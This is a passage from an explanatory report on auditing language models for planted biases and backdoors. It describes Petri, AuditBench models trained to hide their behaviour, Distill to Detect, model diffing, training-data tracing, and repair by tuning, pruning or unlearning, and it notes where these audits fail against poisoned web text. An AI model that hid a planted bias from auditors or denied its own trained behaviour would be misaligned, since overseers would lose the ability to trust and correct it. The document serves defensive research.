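An auditor who doesn't suspect a specific bias can use another language model to search for problems. Anthropic released Petri, a free auditing agent, in October 2025. Petri uses short written instructions to create scenarios, holds long conversations with the model under test and scores the transcripts. Its first run used 111 instructions on 14 leading models and looked for behaviour such as deception and helping users do harm. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 more scenarios and changes that make it harder for a model to detect a test.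 Anthropic has since transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and also describes an add-on that runs the tests with a product's real instructions and software.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of search succeeds. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to admit its behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An investigator agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

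With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Access to Petri's transcripts lowered this to 30.9%, because the agent followed up on behaviors Petri had flagged, often things like self-preservation, and asked fewer questions of its own. The best tool raised success to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many opening passages, and the model under test continued them as plain text, outside the chat format.

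Half of the versions had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents. The document-trained versions were easier to audit, and with the best tool the agent succeeded on 83% to 87% of them. This result may not carry over to poisoned web corpora, even though they also consist of documents. The invented documents described the model's own behaviour, so a model that continued one might well write about its own habit. A web page praising Tarrow kettles doesn't mention any chatbot, so a model trained on it might produce another page praising Tarrow, which would look to the auditor like ordinary web text.

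### Amplifying the difference from a clean version

If the auditor has a clean version, they can look for a bias without guessing its subject. A model with a hidden preference for Fanta gives slightly different probabilities from the clean version even when the question has nothing to do with drinks. Talaei and colleagues developed a method called Distill to Detect to turn these differences into something visible:

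1. Take the suspect model and the clean version from which somebody made it.
2. Freeze the clean version and attach a very small add-on, called a cartridge, which works like a few extra tokens in front of every prompt.
3. Run both on 5,000 everyday instructions, and adjust only the cartridge until the clean version's probabilities are as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. Have an auditing agent question the clean version with the cartridge attached.

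The third step minimises the average gap between two sets of probabilities:

L(α) = average over prompts x of Σ π_B(y|x) × ln[π_B(y|x) / π_α(y|x)]

Here α stands for the numbers in the cartridge, π_B(y|x) is the probability the suspect model gives to the next token y after the text x, and π_α(y|x) is the probability from the clean version with the cartridge. The sum runs over every possible next token and is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the suspect model gives "Fanta" 2%, the clean version with the cartridge gives it 1%, and we group all other tokens as one alternative, the sum is about 0.004.

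The cartridge is too small to copy every difference, so training favours those that reduce the average gap most. A preference for Fanta raises the same few tokens on many prompts, so it takes little capacity to copy. The other differences vary from prompt to prompt, and some of them keep Fanta out of unrelated answers. The cartridge leaves out many of these differences, so the preference appears more openly than in the suspect model. In a model with a planted preference for owls, the eight largest components of the difference contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total difference.

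If this explanation is right, a bigger add-on should work less well, because it has enough capacity to learn the concealment too. The researchers found that it did. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the 16-token one worked best. LoRA add-ons of various sizes also learned the Fanta preference, but Petri identified it in at most 47% of sessions with any of them.

The table shows the share of Petri's sessions that named the planted preference.

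| Model | Preference | Suspect model | After Distill to Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Fanta | 8% | 47% |

The AuditBench investigator improved less on the Llama models, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. Talaei and colleagues also helped Petri by rewriting its instructions, which now told it that the model had a hidden preference and that it should ask short, separate questions about everyday things such as foods, animals and brands. The new instructions described the kind of bias to look for without naming its subject.

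Talaei and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for a clean model, but they report that about 25% of sessions found a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If an auditor ran 30 sessions and flagged the model after any single finding, a false finding that common would get the model flagged more than 99.9% of the time. Talaei and colleagues therefore count how many sessions name the same preference. Even by that measure, 25% is close to the 33% and 37% for the real preferences before amplification, and not very far below the 40% for owls on Qwen.

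The need for a clean version of the model is a bigger obstacle with injected web text, because the model would already have the preference before post-training.

The way the researchers planted the preferences may also have suited the method. As in subliminal learning, they trained the suspect on number sequences to imitate a model that had a written instruction in front of its prompts. The cartridge acts on the model in the same place as such an instruction. They warn that data poisoning may spread a bias over many small changes, which a cartridge would concentrate less well, but they didn't test this. The models they used also had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

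### Other ways to compare two models

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the clean and tuned models directly, without the add-on. They run both models on ordinary web text, subtract the scores the two give to each possible next token, and list the tokens whose scores rise most often. They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. The list pointed to at least a third of the 52. For example, it included "chocolate", which matched the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate.

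"Chocolate" is easier to interpret with the 52 beliefs at hand. Still, an auditor who found "Tarrow" on such a list would at least know what to ask about next.

Comparing written answers instead of scores can miss a bias. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two comparison methods failed to find a planted assumption about users' gender. They found only side effects of the tuning, such as changes in how the model structured its explanations. The paper attributes the failure to how rarely the assumption showed in answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts.

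Internal activity can help when the auditor already has a subject in mind. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures whether tuning moved a subject closer to a set of positive or negative sentences inside the model. This movement tracked the change in the model's answers in 15 of 18 settings. The method's scores for detecting increased bias varied widely, from 0.65 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

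All these methods compare a model with its own earlier version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different companies. They trained a program to break down the internal activity of two models into thousands of recurring patterns, some shared and some reserved for one model. They found a pattern for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and adjusting it switched the model's censorship on sensitive Chinese topics on or off. They also found a pattern for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority.

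This design suits a poisoned web corpus better, because it doesn't require a clean version of the same model. But the patterns it found were broad political leanings, far larger than a preference for one kettle brand, and nothing suggests that anyone planted them. In tests with artificial data, the method found more of the real differences than older versions did but also raised more false alarms. It would also miss a planted claim if both companies had collected it from the same web pages.

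### Swapping names and languages

Once an auditor suspects that a model is biased about a subject, the easiest test is to change one name in the prompt and compare the answers. Lamerton and Roger did this with auditors who knew both the politician and the conditions. The auditors' prompts drew loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the real politician and in 4% to 8% for four others. The comparison matters because a model can look loyal without being trained to be. In one set of Petri's conversations, the smallest untuned model looked loyal 70% of the time.

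An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular bias would have to test many names. Testing 100 politicians under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Testing 100 brands for a preference that doesn't depend on special conditions would take only 2,000. A company could easily run that many, but it would be harder to decide which brands to include.

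Developers already run such tests for political bias. Anthropic has reported measurements of political bias for each Claude model since February 2025, using pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the scoring also covers how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses. Anthropic published the method in November 2025, along with results that Fortune (2025) described as favourable to its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

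Automatic graders, like users, can mistake a neutral tone for equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model could therefore pass such a test even if it helped one side write its argument and gave the other only a polite acknowledgement.

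Asking the same question in several languages is a similar test, which Waight and colleagues used on a large scale to study state media. It should reveal a claim that an injector published in only one language, as long as the model doesn't carry the claim over into others. It can't reveal a claim planted equally well in all the languages compared. Kocher and colleagues found a reason to audit in more than one language even with access to a clean version. One of the 52 planted beliefs was that graders prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. Colour words appeared on the list when they ran the two models on Spanish or multilingual text, so an auditor who used only English text could easily have missed that belief.

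### Tracing answers to training documents

Swapping a name can show that a model prefers Tarrow, but finding out whether the preference came from injected text requires the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word. It works for the Olmo models because the Allen Institute publishes their training data. Only the developer could build such a tool for a commercial chatbot.

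A match shows that a sentence was in the corpus, but not that it caused the answer. A model could have learned Tarrow's reputation from 300 differently worded pages and then produced a sentence that appears in none of them, or one that happens to match an honest review. Tracing is more useful for finding pages that a person should check. If tracing an answer about Tarrow turns up forty comments posted in the same week under unrelated articles, the developer has good reason to suspect a campaign.

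The developer can also have a model read the data. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate each conversation for concern from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poison. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. This worked much better than any of their audits of the finished model, but the poison was plentiful and encouraged political violence, which is easy to recognise. If only 0.001% of documents were poisoned, about one in 1,000 random samples of 100 would contain a poisoned document.

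### Repairing a biased model

Retraining a model without the poisoned documents is the surest repair, but a developer would have to find them first. Researchers could train the clean comparison models in the poisoning experiments this way because they knew exactly which documents to leave out.

The developer may not need to find every planted page. In the earlier example, 250 planted pages raised the favourable share of text about a little-known product from 40% to 63%. If the developer removed 225 of them and no honest pages, the share would fall to 43.5%. The remaining 25 would also be far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to plant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Retraining a large model to correct a bias about one kettle brand would cost too much to be worthwhile, so a developer might leave the pages out of the next model's corpus and look for a cheaper repair in the meantime.

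**Further tuning on clean data** takes far fewer resources, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Talaei and colleagues trained their Llama model, which had a planted preference for owls, on school mathematics problems. Its score on a sample of new problems rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, so the training had clearly changed the model. But it still named the owl in 92% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 94% before. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, by contrast, tuning on general conversation seemed to remove most of a planted brand preference.

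The content of the clean data may explain the difference. Mathematics problems contain nothing that would change a model's preference for owls, while general conversation often includes balanced comparisons. A developer who knew the bias concerned kettles could also tune the model on fair comparisons of them. That would probably correct its answers to similar questions, but the preference might remain in other uses, such as writing a shopping list or summarising reviews. The developer would have to test those separately.

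**Pruning** deletes parts of a model in the hope that a planted behaviour occupies a small area. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this with backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. Deleting half the attention heads cut the backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test.

Deleting components of the model failed to remove negative attitudes. Deleting half of certain components reduced the backdoor's success from 46% to about 26%, but knowledge scores fell from 58% to about 44%. When the researchers deleted 90%, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, yet a judge rated 61% to 81% of their answers to triggered prompts as strongly negative. Ratings of such badly damaged models may not mean much, but the result gives no reason to think that an attitude is stored in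 one removable place.

**Unlearning** tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on particular material, without retraining it from scratch. The best result in the experiments described so far came from I-BAU, an unlearning method that removed most of a backdoor from image classifiers. It lost most of its effect when its trusted set contained a few poisoned images. Talaei and colleagues didn't try unlearning on their owl and Fanta models, and Hughes and colleagues tested pruning instead.

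A planted preference also makes it hard to decide what the model should forget. With a backdoor, the developer wants the trigger to have no effect. But making a model forget everything favourable about Tarrow would also remove what it learned from honest owners, and the model might start recommending Belvane. The right target is the opinion the model would have formed from the honest pages alone, so the developer has to work out which pages were honest.
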